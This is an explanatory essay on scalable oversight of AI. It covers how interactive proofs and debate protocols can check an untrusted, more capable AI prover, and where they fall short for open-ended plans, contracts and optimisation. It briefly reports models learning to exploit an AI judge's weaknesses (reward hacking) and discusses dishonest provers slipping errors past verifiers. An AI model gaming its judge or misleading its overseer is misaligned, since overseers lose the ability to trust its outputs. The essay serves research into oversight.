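# Overseeing AI actions and open-ended outputs with proof methods built for yes-or-no claims

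## What do interactive proofs verify, and what must an AI overseer judge instead?

An interactive proof lets a verifier with little computing power check a claim from a much more powerful prover that it has no reason to trust. The verifier asks questions, the prover answers them, and the verifier then accepts or rejects the claim. The idea comes from theoretical computer science and cryptography. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989; first version presented in 1985) gave the standard definition. AI safety researchers adopted interactive proofs because people increasingly have to judge the work of AI systems that know more than they do. In this use, the AI system is the prover, and the verifier is an overseer, who may be a human or a weaker AI model.

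The theory of interactive proofs deals with claims that are either true or false. AI systems mostly produce other things, such as programs, plans, series of actions on a computer, and forty-page reports. A report can't be true in the way that "17 is prime" is true, and two quite different reports may both be good. How much of the theory applies to these outputs depends on distinctions from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computational tasks need.

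### Deciding, searching and optimising

In complexity theory, a decision problem is a question that has a yes-or-no answer for every input. For example, the input could be a road map that shows some towns and the length of every road between them, and the question could be whether the map has a round trip through all the towns that is shorter than 100 km. The maps for which the answer is yes form a language, which in this field means a set of strings, since a computer stores each map as a string of symbols. A membership claim is the claim that a given input belongs to a given language, such as "This map has a round trip through all its towns that is shorter than 100 km."

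A driver would rather have the trip itself than a yes-or-no answer about whether one exists. "Find a round trip under 100 km" is a search problem, which the textbook *P, NP, and NP-Completeness* describes as finding, for a given instance x, a solution y that relates to x in some predetermined way. Here x is a map, and the relation R(x, y) holds when y is a round trip through all the towns on x with a total length under 100 km. A map may have hundreds of such trips, one, or none, and any of them solves the problem. "Find the shortest round trip" is an optimisation problem, in which the output must be acceptable and no other acceptable output may have a better value, which here means a shorter length.

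These tasks differ in how easily someone can check the result. A 94 km trip settles the yes-or-no question, because the verifier only has to check that it visits every town and add up the distances. Such evidence is called a certificate, or witness. The class NP consists of the decision problems in which every yes has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Nobody knows a kind of short certificate that would prove the "no" for every map without a trip under 100 km. The 94 km trip also leaves open whether there is one of 89 km, and proving that a trip is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one.

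### What chance and conversation add

Interactive proofs extend checking beyond certificates. In Goldwasser and colleagues' definition, the verifier has only polynomial time, the prover has unlimited computing power, and both may toss coins and exchange messages. The exchange is an interactive proof for a language if it satisfies completeness and soundness. Completeness means that if the input is in the language, a prover who follows the rules gets the verifier to accept with overwhelming probability. Soundness means that if the input is not in the language, no prover can get the verifier to accept with more than a tiny probability. Repeating the exchange can make that probability arbitrarily small. The verifier has to trust its own coin tosses, but it doesn't have to trust the prover or know how it works.

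The definition of an interactive proof favours yes-instances, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out. When the input is outside the language, the prover does not have to convince the verifier of that. A rejection may therefore mean that the claim was false, or that the prover argued badly for a true one.

Interaction helps only when the prover cannot foresee the verifier's questions. If it could, it could write down the whole exchange beforehand and hand it over as an ordinary certificate, as Goldreich explains in *Invitation to Complexity Theory*. A small-number version of a protocol from the 1989 paper shows how unpredictable questions help. When the square of a whole number is divided by 7, the remainder is 1, 2 or 4, unless the number is divisible by 7. Suppose the prover claims that 3 is not such a remainder. The verifier secretly picks a number, squares it and tosses a coin. On tails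 it leaves the square alone, and on heads it multiplies the square by 3. It then divides the result by 7, sends the prover only the remainder and asks whether the coin landed heads or tails.

If the claim is true, the prover can always tell how the coin landed, because untouched squares leave remainders of 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7, and squares times 3 leave 3, 5 or 6. The same claim about 2 would be false. Squares times 2 also leave 1, 2 or 4, each as often as before, so the message doesn't reveal how the coin landed and the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing right in all twenty rounds is about one in a million. Anyone can list the squares for 7, but the protocol is meant for numbers so long that no verifier could.

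In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of languages that have interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class of decision problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long the computation runs. So a verifier who can do little more than arithmetic can use an interactive proof to check the claim that a map has no round trip under 100 km, for which no short certificate is known, or a claim about exactly how many such trips there are.

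### Human judgment as an oracle

Shamir's theorem requires a computation that someone has written out in full, which is possible for "under 100 km" but not for "a fair contract". *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses the drafting of laws and contracts as its motivating example. The text may run to hundreds of pages, a misplaced comma can cost millions, and whether a passage is correct depends on human judgment, ultimately a court's. No program computes that judgment, but a program can query a person for it.

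The method represents human judgment as an oracle, a function that takes a string of bits and returns 0 or 1. The prover and verifier can query the oracle but can't see how it works inside. An oracle can also represent a search engine, a sensor or a database. In training, each query by the verifier requires a human rater to read something and give a verdict, which costs money. When the prover queries the oracle, the AI model instead uses what it has already learned to predict what the rater would say. The method saves money by keeping the verifier's queries few.

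A result about proofs "relativises" if it holds no matter which oracle the computation can consult. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) applies this property to proof systems, requiring their guarantees to hold with respect to any oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. Its proof translates a logical formula into a polynomial and has the verifier evaluate the polynomial at random points, most of which correspond to no true-or-false input. This works for a written-out formula because the polynomial has a value everywhere. But a human rater, treated as an oracle, gives verdicts only on real questions, so the verifier would have nothing to look up at the other points.

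The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute therefore holds that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes this view and builds on it. The requirement is a rule of thumb with exceptions. The older techniques remain available where the verifier is a program with known code, such as a checker for formal mathematics. The paper also shows that, even with an oracle, a single prover can suffice if the computation tolerates some wrong answers from the oracle. But for work that only people can judge, the rule excludes most of the classical theorems.

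Debate recovers much of the power that interactive proofs lose when an oracle is involved, but it requires a second prover. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides who won. Because only one side can win, each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The researchers hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but they say this is an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. In the formal version, a polynomial-time algorithm replaces the human, and one debater tries to make it output yes while the other tries to make it output no. With perfect play and a number of turns polynomial in the length of the question, the game can decide every problem in PSPACE. This result relativises because the judge only has to answer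 the question at the end of the debate and never has to be translated into a polynomial. However, the verifier now depends on one of two powerful systems to argue for the truth, and to do so well enough to win.

### What the overseer receives

The practical aim is scalable oversight, which means assessing whether an action that an AI system has taken or proposes to take is good, using methods that keep working when the system is very capable and knows a great deal. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the concern that people may be unable to judge AI systems' actions efficiently once those systems match or exceed people at many tasks. Often the obstacle is time. A reviewer could understand almost any single change to a program if given a week, but could not spend a week on each of ten thousand changes.

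That definition depends heavily on the word "good", which has no counterpart in the theory of proofs. A formal verifier starts with an agreed input, an exactly defined language, and a claim that connects the two. Goldreich remarks that complexity theory deals with problems whose answers are already implicit in the problem statement, so solving them means processing that statement, whereas in other disciplines one may have to consult records or run new experiments. An overseer nearly always faces problems of the second kind.

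Suppose the driver asks an AI assistant for a nice round trip through the towns, not too long. The map does not show this week's roadworks. "Not too long" might mean 100 km or 130. The driver's low car cannot take gravel, but the driver did not think to mention it. A dozen trips would be satisfactory, and a few would please the driver more than the rest. The request does not define a language until somebody writes one, such as "under 100 km, paved roads only". A verifier can then check membership in that language rigorously, but the written criteria may not be what the driver wanted.

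Theory papers often describe realistic, open-ended tasks well in their introductions. The clearest recent case is *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which begins with an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The request is open-ended, many decisions have several plausible choices, and some requirements are unstated, such as that the agent should not compute statistics for hundreds of subgroups and then write up the most surprising one. The formal part of the paper represents the task as a language and human judgment as an oracle that returns one bit. Its worked example checks a single claim in the finished research paper, that a certain statistical assumption is justified, and counts the claim as true if a majority of the correct published papers support it. This is a sensible check, but it does not assess whether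 the project was a good response to the request.

Papers across the field make the same step from choosing an action to deciding a yes-or-no question. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), which studies how debaters could learn what a judge accepts, introduces a function from the current state of the world to "the desired action", but one section later it restricts the possible outputs to {0, 1}. Even the first function assigns only one desired action to each state, so it can't represent two equally good actions. Irving and colleagues speak of "a question or proposed action" and illustrate their game with the question of where to go on vacation, which has any number of answers, but their formal judge takes a statement and returns true or false. Chen and colleagues begin with a long legal contract and end with a proof that a certain circuit outputs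 1. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the human oversight a debate requires by the number of bits of the debate that a judge must read to decide a function whose value is 0 or 1.

Two papers go somewhat beyond yes-or-no claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define their languages by yes-or-no questions and remark in one sentence that standard reductions extend this to search problems. They also treat the case in which an AI model proposes a plan and argues that it will have the desired outcome, with the plan as the witness. They consider such problems arguably the most important for safety. Guan and colleagues imagine a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and returns one bit for each law, showing whether it was violated. Their theorem covers outputs of many bits, but each input still has exactly one correct output, the one that the agreed computation produces.

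It is reasonable for proof methods to focus on yes-or-no claims, because decision problems have the best-developed theory and an algorithm that solves one can often be adapted to solve the corresponding search problem. A yes-or-no claim can also be about a long and complicated object, as in "this contract is acceptable". The difficulty is in defining "acceptable". The oracle model stipulates that whatever the human judges say is correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) objects that a person deciding whether to accept a model's answer is in a different position, because that person is the verifier and may carry out a check wrongly. The paper's own guarantees therefore depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the human makes a mistake in carrying out the check, and both rates have to be supplied for each application.

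Experiments have a similar gap. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies models that learn mathematics from another AI model's verdicts and may learn to exploit that judge's weaknesses instead of improving. The paper cautions that results may differ on the tasks most relevant to oversight, those with value judgments or ambiguous correctness.

Using a proof protocol on a plan or a report raises three questions. The first is how to turn a task with many acceptable outputs into claims that are true or false. The second is what this conversion loses when all the outputs pass but some are better than others. The third is who chooses the claims, since a proof can be sound but establish the wrong claim.

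## How does the task of finding an answer reduce to checkable claims?

The simplest way to turn a search problem into a true-or-false claim is to wait for the output. Once the AI system has produced an output y for the input x, "y is acceptable for x" is either true or false. This is a claim that the pair (x, y) belongs to the language of all pairs for which the required relation R holds.

Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 91. If the prover offers 7 and 13, the verifier multiplies them, gets 91 and accepts. The verifier doesn't need to know how the prover found them. For much longer numbers, the search might take the prover years, while the multiplication would still take the verifier only a moment.

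Checking whether a pair belongs to R is often harder than multiplying. But "this contract is acceptable for this client" is still a claim that a pair belongs to R, so an overseer can check it with an interactive proof or a debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat plans this way. Under their assumptions, the number of human judgments needed to settle the claim does not grow with the length of the model's argument for its plan.

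A claim about a pair covers only the output in that pair. It does not establish whether a better output exists or why the AI system chose this one over others that would pass. If the prover reports that no acceptable output exists, there is no pair to check.

### One claim per bit

Some tasks, such as adding a column of numbers or running a program on a particular input, have exactly one correct output. Such a task is a function f, and f(x) is its output on input x. A verifier can apply theorems about one-bit answers to a longer output by splitting it into claims of the form "bit i of f(x) is 1".

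Let f(x) be the largest prime factor of x. Then f(91) is 13, which is 1101 in binary. The claim "bit i is 1" is true for the first, second and fourth bits and false for the third. To be sure of 1101, the verifier needs proof of the 0 as well as the 1s. An interactive proof system for a language need not provide proof that an input lies outside it, so the verifier also needs a proof system for "bit i is 0". This is easy when f is a program with known code, because "the program outputs 0 for bit i" and "the program outputs 1 for bit i" are both claims about the program's run. It is often more convenient to treat the input and output as a pair and prove the single claim "f(91) = 13", which covers all the bits.

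Checking claims about single bits can let a wrong output through when several outputs are acceptable. For example, 7 and 13 are both factors of 91, and in four-digit binary they are 0111 and 1101. Taking the first two digits from 13 and the last two from 7 gives 1111, or 15, which does not divide 91 even though each digit matches a correct answer. Similarly, a clause from one good contract may contradict a clause from another.

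The remedy is a rule that singles out one output, such as "the largest prime factor". But if the overseer would accept any of several answers, such a rule can make the task harder than it needs to be. Jenner and Torán survey the known results in *The Complexity of Obtaining Solutions for Problems in NP and NL*. For many problems, finding the best solution is as hard as anything a polynomial-time computer can do with an oracle for NP. Finding the middle solution in an ordered list is probably harder still.

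### Searching with yes-or-no questions

Yes-or-no answers can also guide the search itself. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cal may attend a meeting. At least one of Ann and Bob must come, Cal must come if Ann does, and Bob and Cal must not both come. If a, b and c stand for "Ann comes", "Bob comes" and "Cal comes", the conditions form the formula

(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c).

A formula is satisfiable if some choice of true or false for each variable makes the whole formula true. Such a choice is a satisfying assignment, and the language of all satisfiable formulas has the name SAT. Imagine an oracle that always answers correctly whether a formula is satisfiable but never reveals an assignment. The search then goes as follows:

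1. Is the formula satisfiable at all? Yes.
2. Is it still satisfiable if a is true? Yes, so a stays true.
3. Is it satisfiable if a and b are both true? No, because Cal would have to come on Ann's account and stay away on Bob's. So b must be false.
4. Is it satisfiable if a is true, b is false and c is true? Yes.

Ann and Cal attend. A formula with 100 variables would need 101 questions, whereas trying every assignment could take about 10^30 attempts.

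Jenner and Torán describe the general method, called prefix search. Each question has the form "Does some solution for x begin with the string u?", and each answer fixes about one more bit. The method works for every search problem whose solutions are short and quick to check. However, its questions concern partial solutions, and a decision procedure for the original problem may only determine whether x has a solution. This makes no difference for SAT, because setting a variable to true in a formula produces another formula. Complexity theorists call this property self-reducibility.

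The search is less reliable when an untrusted prover replaces the oracle. Suppose the prover falsely answers yes to question 3. The verifier sets a and b to true, and the assignment then breaks one of the conditions whatever the value of c. The verifier can detect this by checking the assignment against the formula, and the failed check shows that the prover made a mistake or lied. If the final assignment passes the check, the formula is satisfiable regardless of the prover's answers.

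A false no is more dangerous because the final check may not catch it. If the prover falsely says at the start that the formula is unsatisfiable, the verifier has nothing to check. If the prover falsely answers no to question 2, the verifier sets a to false and ends up with a meeting that Bob attends alone. That result also satisfies every condition, so it passes the final check, and the prover has in effect chosen who attends.

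An assignment therefore confirms a yes answer, but a no answer needs a separate proof. The same is true in software. To show that a program can crash, a model can supply an input that crashes it, and the overseer only has to run the program on that input. Showing that no input can crash the program requires an argument that covers all inputs.

### When deciding is easier than proving

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use reductions from search to decision to extend their results beyond yes-or-no questions. In *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*, Bellare and Goldwasser (1994) examined whether such a reduction always exists. They start from a relation R whose solutions are short and quick to check, and define the language L as the set of inputs that have at least one solution. Search reduces to decision for R if a polynomial-time algorithm can find a solution for every input in L by querying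 an oracle that decides whether any given input is in L.

Several relations can define the same language, and search may reduce to decision for some of them but not others. Every whole number above 1 has a prime factorisation, so an oracle for the question "Does x have a prime factorisation?" always answers yes and is no help in factoring. But a trivial relation, in which the empty string counts as a solution for every such number, defines the same language and makes search easy. Bellare and Goldwasser therefore say that search reduces to decision for a language if it does so for at least one relation that defines it. This makes a negative result stronger, since the reduction must fail for every such relation. However, an overseer usually cares about one particular relation, and the trivial one doesn't help someone who needs a number's factors.

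For NP-complete languages the reduction always works. A language in NP is NP-complete if a computer can translate every problem in NP into it in polynomial time. SAT is one example. The prefix-search question "Does some solution for x begin with u?" is in NP, because any such solution is a certificate for a yes answer. If L is NP-complete, the searcher can therefore translate this question into one about L and ask the oracle for L.

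For other languages in NP the reduction may fail. Bellare and Goldwasser proved that if two complexity classes, EE and NEE, differ, then NP contains a language for which search does not reduce to decision. EE contains the problems that a computer can solve in double-exponential time, which means at most 2^(c·2^n) steps for inputs of length n and some constant c. NEE contains the problems for which a computer can check a certificate for a yes answer within a time bound of the same form. Nobody has proved that EE and NEE differ, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of decision problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. *On the Computational Power of Extensional ESO* (2025) still cites the theorem as conditional.

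The proof uses a language with so few possible members that its oracle is almost useless. Bellare and Goldwasser take a problem that is in NEE but not in EE and pad each input with an enormous number of zeros. Because running time is measured against input length, the padded problem is in NP but still outside P. Only about log n of the strings of length up to n have the right form to be members, and a computer can recognise that form quickly.

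Now suppose that some algorithm could find certificates by asking an oracle for this language. The answer to nearly all of its questions would obviously be no. So few questions would remain that a computer could run the algorithm without the oracle, once for every possible combination of answers. For 20 open questions, that means about a million runs. If the input is in the language, the run with the right answers produces a certificate, which the computer can check. If no run produces a valid certificate, the input is not in the language. This would decide the language in polynomial time, which is impossible because the language is outside P.

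Bellare and Goldwasser also express the question in terms of provers. They call a proof system for L competitive if its honest prover needs only polynomial time and an oracle for L. Such a prover can tell which claims are true but has no other special power, while soundness must still hold against dishonest provers of unlimited power. When the proof is a single certificate, a competitive system exists exactly when search reduces to decision. Bellare and Goldwasser show that even when conversation and coin tosses are allowed, some language in NP has no competitive interactive proof, unless a computer that tosses coins can solve every problem in NEE in double-exponential time with a small chance of error.

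That language is artificial, but the paper also offers a natural candidate, quadratic residuosity, which asks whether a number is the remainder when some square is divided by N. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff's coin-toss protocol proves that a number is not such a remainder. Its prover only has to tell such remainders from other numbers, so the protocol is competitive. Proving that a number is such a remainder seems to require more. For N = 91, 30 is such a remainder because 11² = 121 = 91 + 30, and the obvious proof is to reveal 11. But finding such roots is closely tied to factoring. For example, 24² also leaves the remainder 30, and the difference between the two roots, 24 − 11 = 13, is a factor of 91. Every interactive proof Bellare and Goldwasser knew for this kind of claim required a prover who could factor N, and they knew of no way to factor N with only an oracle for quadratic residuosity.

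A competitive proof does exist for the case in which N is the product of a fixed number of different odd primes. With two primes, the numbers that share no factor with N fall into four classes, one of which contains all the remainders of squares. Two numbers are in the same class exactly when their product is in the class of squares. The prover picks one number from each of the other three classes. It then uses the coin-toss protocol to show that none of the three is the remainder of a square, that no two of them share a class, and that x shares a class with none of them, so x must be in the class of squares. Proving this one positive claim therefore takes nine proofs of negative claims. The number of classes doubles with each additional prime, so the method becomes impractical when N has many prime factors.

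A model could in principle sort contracts perfectly into sound and unsound ones and still be unable to produce evidence that would convince a weaker checker. Training models to give correct verdicts might therefore not make those verdicts checkable.

This gap matters less when the AI system made the thing under review. Goldreich (2017), in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, distinguishes a prover that can only decide claims from one that also receives a certificate. A model that has just written a program is often more like the prover with a certificate, since the program is the solution and the model may also have a record of how it wrote it. The theorem also does not prevent an overseer from asking richer questions. Prefix search always works if the model can correctly judge whether a partial solution can be completed, so the extension to search problems that Brown-Cohen and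 colleagues mention is sound if they can choose the yes-or-no questions. Finally, the theorem does not show that contracts or research plans resemble the sparse language in its proof.

Another response is to train models to prove their answers, as Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum did with self-proving models. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes these as trained models that a fixed verifier questions about each answer. Chen and colleagues point out that soundness holds as usual, but the model's ability to prove correct answers is guaranteed only on average over a distribution of inputs. The approach also works only for computations that already have an interactive proof, which rules out most tasks that depend on human judgment.

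### How errors accumulate

Splitting one output into many claims creates many chances of error. Suppose a plan is acceptable only if 500 claims are all true, and an overseer has an independent 99% chance of judging each one correctly. The overseer will misjudge five claims on average, and the probability of judging all 500 correctly is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

The damage can be greater when later claims depend on earlier ones. In the search for a meeting, a wrong yes about Ann and Bob leaves no acceptable decision about Cal. In a search with 500 steps, a mistake at the third can make all the later answers useless, even if each is correct, because they answer questions that should never have come up. A quick check of the finished output, if one exists, shows that something went wrong but not where.

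Repetition reduces the error on each claim. If three people judge every claim and the majority decides, the probability that all 500 verdicts are right rises from 0.7% to about 86%. With five people it rises to about 99.5%, which takes 2,500 judgments. Bellare and Goldwasser use the same technique in their proof about interactive proofs. They start with a test that is wrong up to a third of the time and repeat it a number of times proportional to the input length n. The majority verdict is then wrong with probability at most 2^−n.

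These figures depend on errors being independent. A formal verifier can ensure this by tossing new coins each time, but human judges may share a misconception, in which case a hundred of them may be no better than one. Shared errors would also change the original calculation. If all of an overseer's mistakes came from one misunderstanding that affected 1% of plans, the overseer would judge all 500 claims correctly in the other 99%, and repetition would not correct the mistakes in the affected plans. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that earlier work by Zhang and Sedoc (2025) on people questioning language models assumed independent rounds and an idealised verifier.

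One can also design the task so that a few errors don't matter. Chen and colleagues call a computation robust if its output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. A wrong answer may change which questions the computation asks next, and the output must stay the same despite those changes, but only the wrong answers themselves count towards the permitted fraction. If a plan fails when any one of 500 claims is false, checking it is not robust, because a single wrong judgment can reverse the verdict. Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as rephrasing a question or asking several people, could make many natural tasks robust, but they leave a formal account to future work.

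### When nobody can write down the relation

So far the relation R has been something a person could write down, such as "the product is 91" or "the assignment satisfies the formula". Nobody can do this for "a fair contract", so a human judge serves as the oracle, and the membership claim becomes "the judge, after seeing x and y, would accept y". This claim is about the judge, so it answers the original question only to the extent that the judge's verdicts are correct. If lawyers tend to overlook a certain kind of hidden liability, a contract that contains one may still belong to the language, and a sound proof would then confirm that it does.

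The claim also depends on how the judge works. A lawyer may reach a different verdict on the same contract in ten minutes than in a month, so the two time limits may define different languages. The judge in the game of Irving and colleagues sees only a short debate, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues aim at the verdict that humans would reach after very long and careful analysis. Their approach only works if the models can lay out their reasoning in a form that humans could follow in such an analysis.

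Real judges also disagree with each other and with themselves, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat each verdict as random. They define the answer for an input as yes if some proposed solution would pass with a probability above two thirds, and no if every proposed solution would pass with a probability below one third. An input whose best solution would pass half the time fits neither condition, although an overseer would probably want to know about a contract that divides experts evenly.

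Even with a judge as the oracle, someone has to specify which questions go to the judge and how the answers combine into a verdict. Chen and colleagues assume the verifier has a description of the whole computation but is too weak to carry it out. They leave open whether any protocol could work for a verifier without such a description, as when people train an AI system on a task they don't know how to do themselves.

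## How can an overseer check that an answer is the best, or good enough?

If the verifier can compute a score for every acceptable output, where lower is better, yes-or-no questions can also find the output with the lowest score. Suppose a map has at least one round trip, and the length of every round trip is a whole number of metres between 0 and 1,000,000. A truthful oracle answers questions of the form "Is there a round trip of length at most k?" The search starts with k = 500,000, and each answer halves the range that could contain the shortest length. There are 1,000,001 possible lengths and 2^20 is 1,048,576, so 20 questions always suffice. Prefix search can then find a trip of the shortest length.

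When the answers come from an untrusted prover, the verifier doesn't need to check all 20. Say the search ends at 89,400. A trip of that cost confirms every yes, because each yes was about a limit of 89,400 or more. If no trip costs 89,399 or less, every no was true as well. The prover can therefore skip the questions, announce 89,400 and prove two claims:

- Some round trip costs 89,400.
- No round trip costs 89,399 or less.

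Errors don't accumulate here as they do when a plan depends on 500 separate judgments. Only the second claim is hard to check, because it is about every round trip on the map. With 20 towns and a road between every two of them, there are about 6 × 10^16 round trips, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need almost two years. With 30 towns it would need about 140 trillion years.

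Papadimitriou and Yannakakis defined a complexity class, DP, for such pairs of claims in *The Complexity of Facets (and Some Facets of Complexity)* (1984). A language is in DP if it consists of the strings that belong to one NP language but not to another. They proved that the exact travelling salesman problem, deciding whether the shortest round trip has length exactly k, is DP-complete. This means that the problem is in DP and that a computer can translate every other problem in DP into it in polynomial time.

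If every true claim of the form "the shortest trip is exactly k" had a short certificate, NP would equal coNP, the class of decision problems in which every no has a short certificate. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which is still open. The nearest recent result is on VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that researchers have regarded as a warm-up since the late 1970s. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026.

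Shamir's theorem provides an interactive proof that no trip is cheaper, as long as a program can compute the costs. But the honest prover in the standard protocol has to compute sums over all possible trips. An AI system that is very good at finding cheap trips may be unable to do that, so it could find the best trip without being able to prove that it is the best.

### When a short certificate exists

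For some optimisation problems, a short certificate can also prove that no better answer exists. The classic example is linear programming, where the quantity to optimise and the constraints use only sums of variables multiplied by fixed numbers.

Suppose a bakery makes x batches of bread and y batches of cake, and part-batches are allowed. Its profit, in hundreds of euros, is 3x + 2y. The oven has time for four batches. There are 6 kg of butter, of which a batch of bread takes 1 kg and a batch of cake 3 kg, and there is enough yeast for three batches of bread. The task is to maximise 3x + 2y subject to

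x + y ≤ 4
x + 3y ≤ 6
x ≤ 3
x, y ≥ 0.

An AI system proposes three batches of bread and one of cake. The verifier checks that (3, 1) satisfies every constraint and gives a profit of 11. To prove that no plan earns more, the AI system tells the verifier to double the first constraint and add the third. Doubling gives 2x + 2y ≤ 8, and adding x ≤ 3 gives 3x + 2y ≤ 11. The left side is the profit, so no plan can earn more than 11. The whole certificate is the multipliers 2, 0 and 1, one for each resource constraint.

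Other multipliers give weaker bounds. Tripling the first constraint gives 3x + 3y ≤ 12, and because y can't be negative, 3x + 2y can't exceed 12. A verifier who had only this bound would still know that the value at (3, 1) is at most 1 below the maximum.

Finding the multipliers that give the lowest bound is itself a linear programme, called the dual. The duality theorem guarantees that if the original programme has a best value, the lowest bound from the dual equals it. So every optimal answer to a linear programme has a certificate of this kind. The verifier only has to multiply and add, even when there are thousands of variables, and doesn't need to know how the multipliers were found.

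The guarantee disappears when the variables must be whole numbers. Suppose there are five jobs and any two of them clash, so a worker can take only one. Each of the ten pairs of jobs gives a constraint that the number taken from that pair is at most 1. Each job appears in four of these constraints, so adding them up shows that four times the total is at most 10, and the total is at most 2.5. The true maximum is 1, but no other multipliers for these ten constraints can give a limit below 2.5, because taking half of every job satisfies all ten and reaches 2.5.

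A prover can often close such a gap by splitting the problem into cases, such as "the trip uses the road from A to B" and "the trip does not use it", and giving a separate bound for each. The number of cases may become enormous, but not always. *Certification of an Optimal TSP Tour Through 85,900 Cities* (Applegate et al., 2009) provides data and a program that others can use to confirm that a particular tour is the shortest. The theorems about NP and coNP concern the worst inputs, and an overseer's actual map may be much easier.

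### How close to the best can a certificate get?

Often the overseer doesn't need the best answer. If any trip under 100 km will do, a 94 km trip is its own proof, and nobody has to show that no shorter trip exists. But someone has to choose the limit, and an overseer who accepts 94 km would probably want to know if a 60 km trip existed.

A rough lower bound can help an overseer check that an answer is good enough. A round trip that visits each town once uses two roads at every town. The overseer can add up the lengths of the two shortest roads at each town, then halve the total because each road has two ends. No trip can be shorter than the result. If it is 85 km, a 94 km trip is at most 9 km longer than the shortest one, even if nobody knows what the shortest one is.

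For some problems, theorists know how close such bounds can always get to the best possible value. In the Max-Cut problem, the task is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many connections as possible run between the groups. For example, a manager might want to divide the staff into two shifts that separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. It is easy to check that a given division separates 900 pairs, but harder to check that no division separates more than 1,000, because that claim covers every possible division.

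The best general bound comes from semidefinite programming, an extension of linear programming. It replaces each person's shift with an arrow of length 1 that can point in any direction. A quarrelling pair whose arrows form an angle θ adds (1 − cos θ)/2 to the total, which is 1 if the arrows point in opposite directions and 0 if they point the same way. Every division into two shifts corresponds to an arrangement in which all the arrows lie along one line, so the highest total over all arrangements is at least the number of quarrelling pairs that the best division separates. A computer can find that highest total efficiently, to any desired accuracy, and a dual certificate confirms it.

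For example, suppose five people sit in a ring and each quarrels with both neighbours. The best division into two groups separates four of the five quarrelling pairs. If each person is represented by an arrow instead, neighbours' arrows can all be 144° apart, so each pair contributes about 0.905 and the bound is about 4.52.

Goemans and Williamson showed in 1995 that the bound is never much further off than this. They cut the space of arrows in two with a random plane through the centre, or its equivalent in higher dimensions, and assigned each person to a shift according to which side their arrow was on. The cut separates two arrows at an angle θ with probability θ/180°, which is always at least about 0.878 times the pair's contribution to the bound. On average, the random division separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the bound allows. Every network therefore has a division and a certificate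 that together prove that the division is at least 87.8% as good as the best.

Whether anyone could improve on 0.878 used to depend on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof implies that, for many optimisation problems, even approximations slightly better than those from semidefinite programming are NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP. Aaronson also quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that OpenAI has separate proofs for Max-Cut and all constraint satisfaction problems that give the best possible hardness results without using the conjecture.

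These results limit certificates as well as algorithms. The NP-hard task is to distinguish networks where some division separates at least a certain share of the pairs from networks where no division separates more than about 0.878 of that share. If every network had a short certificate whose bound was within a ratio of 0.88 of the best division, the bound for a network of the second kind would fall below the share that defines the first kind. The certificate would therefore prove that the network isn't of the first kind. An NP-hard problem would then have short certificates for its no answers, and NP would equal coNP.

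So unless NP = coNP, there are networks for which no short certificate can prove a division to be more than about 88% as good as the best. A more capable AI system could not get round this, because the certificates it would need do not exist. Interactive proofs and debates can still establish the exact maximum, since the limit applies only to evidence that the prover hands over in one piece. Many particular networks also have better certificates. For a hundred separate rings of five people, the semidefinite bound is 452 pairs, but a simpler argument proves that the maximum is 400. Going once round a ring leads back to the starting shift, so the shift must change an even number of times. A division can therefore separate at most four of the five pairs in each ring.

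### Claims with a gap

Some networks fall between the two kinds in the Max-Cut result, and the hardness result doesn't apply to them. Complexity theorists call a problem with such in-between cases a gap problem. The verifier must accept the yes cases and reject the no cases, but it may accept or reject anything in between.

Gap problems also suit calculations with rounded numbers. In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) study the case where a prover reports the result of a long calculation and both prover and verifier have to round. They set two thresholds, Δ₀ and the larger Δ. The verifier must accept if the reported number is within Δ₀ of the exact result, and must reject with high probability if it is more than Δ away.

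Suppose an AI system reports that a beam will sag by 12.3 mm, and the thresholds are 0.1 mm and 1 mm. If the exact result of the calculation is 12.35 mm, the report passes. If it is 14 mm, the report almost certainly fails. If it is 12.8 mm, either verdict is allowed.

Running an ordinary interactive proof and ignoring small discrepancies isn't safe, because a dishonest prover could use the tolerance in every round to make a large error look slightly smaller, until it was small enough to pass. Das and colleagues prevent this by choosing the tolerances in reverse order, starting from the verifier's last check, which compares the prover's claims with the original input. With those tolerances, an error above Δ in the result almost certainly leaves an error too large to pass at every later step.

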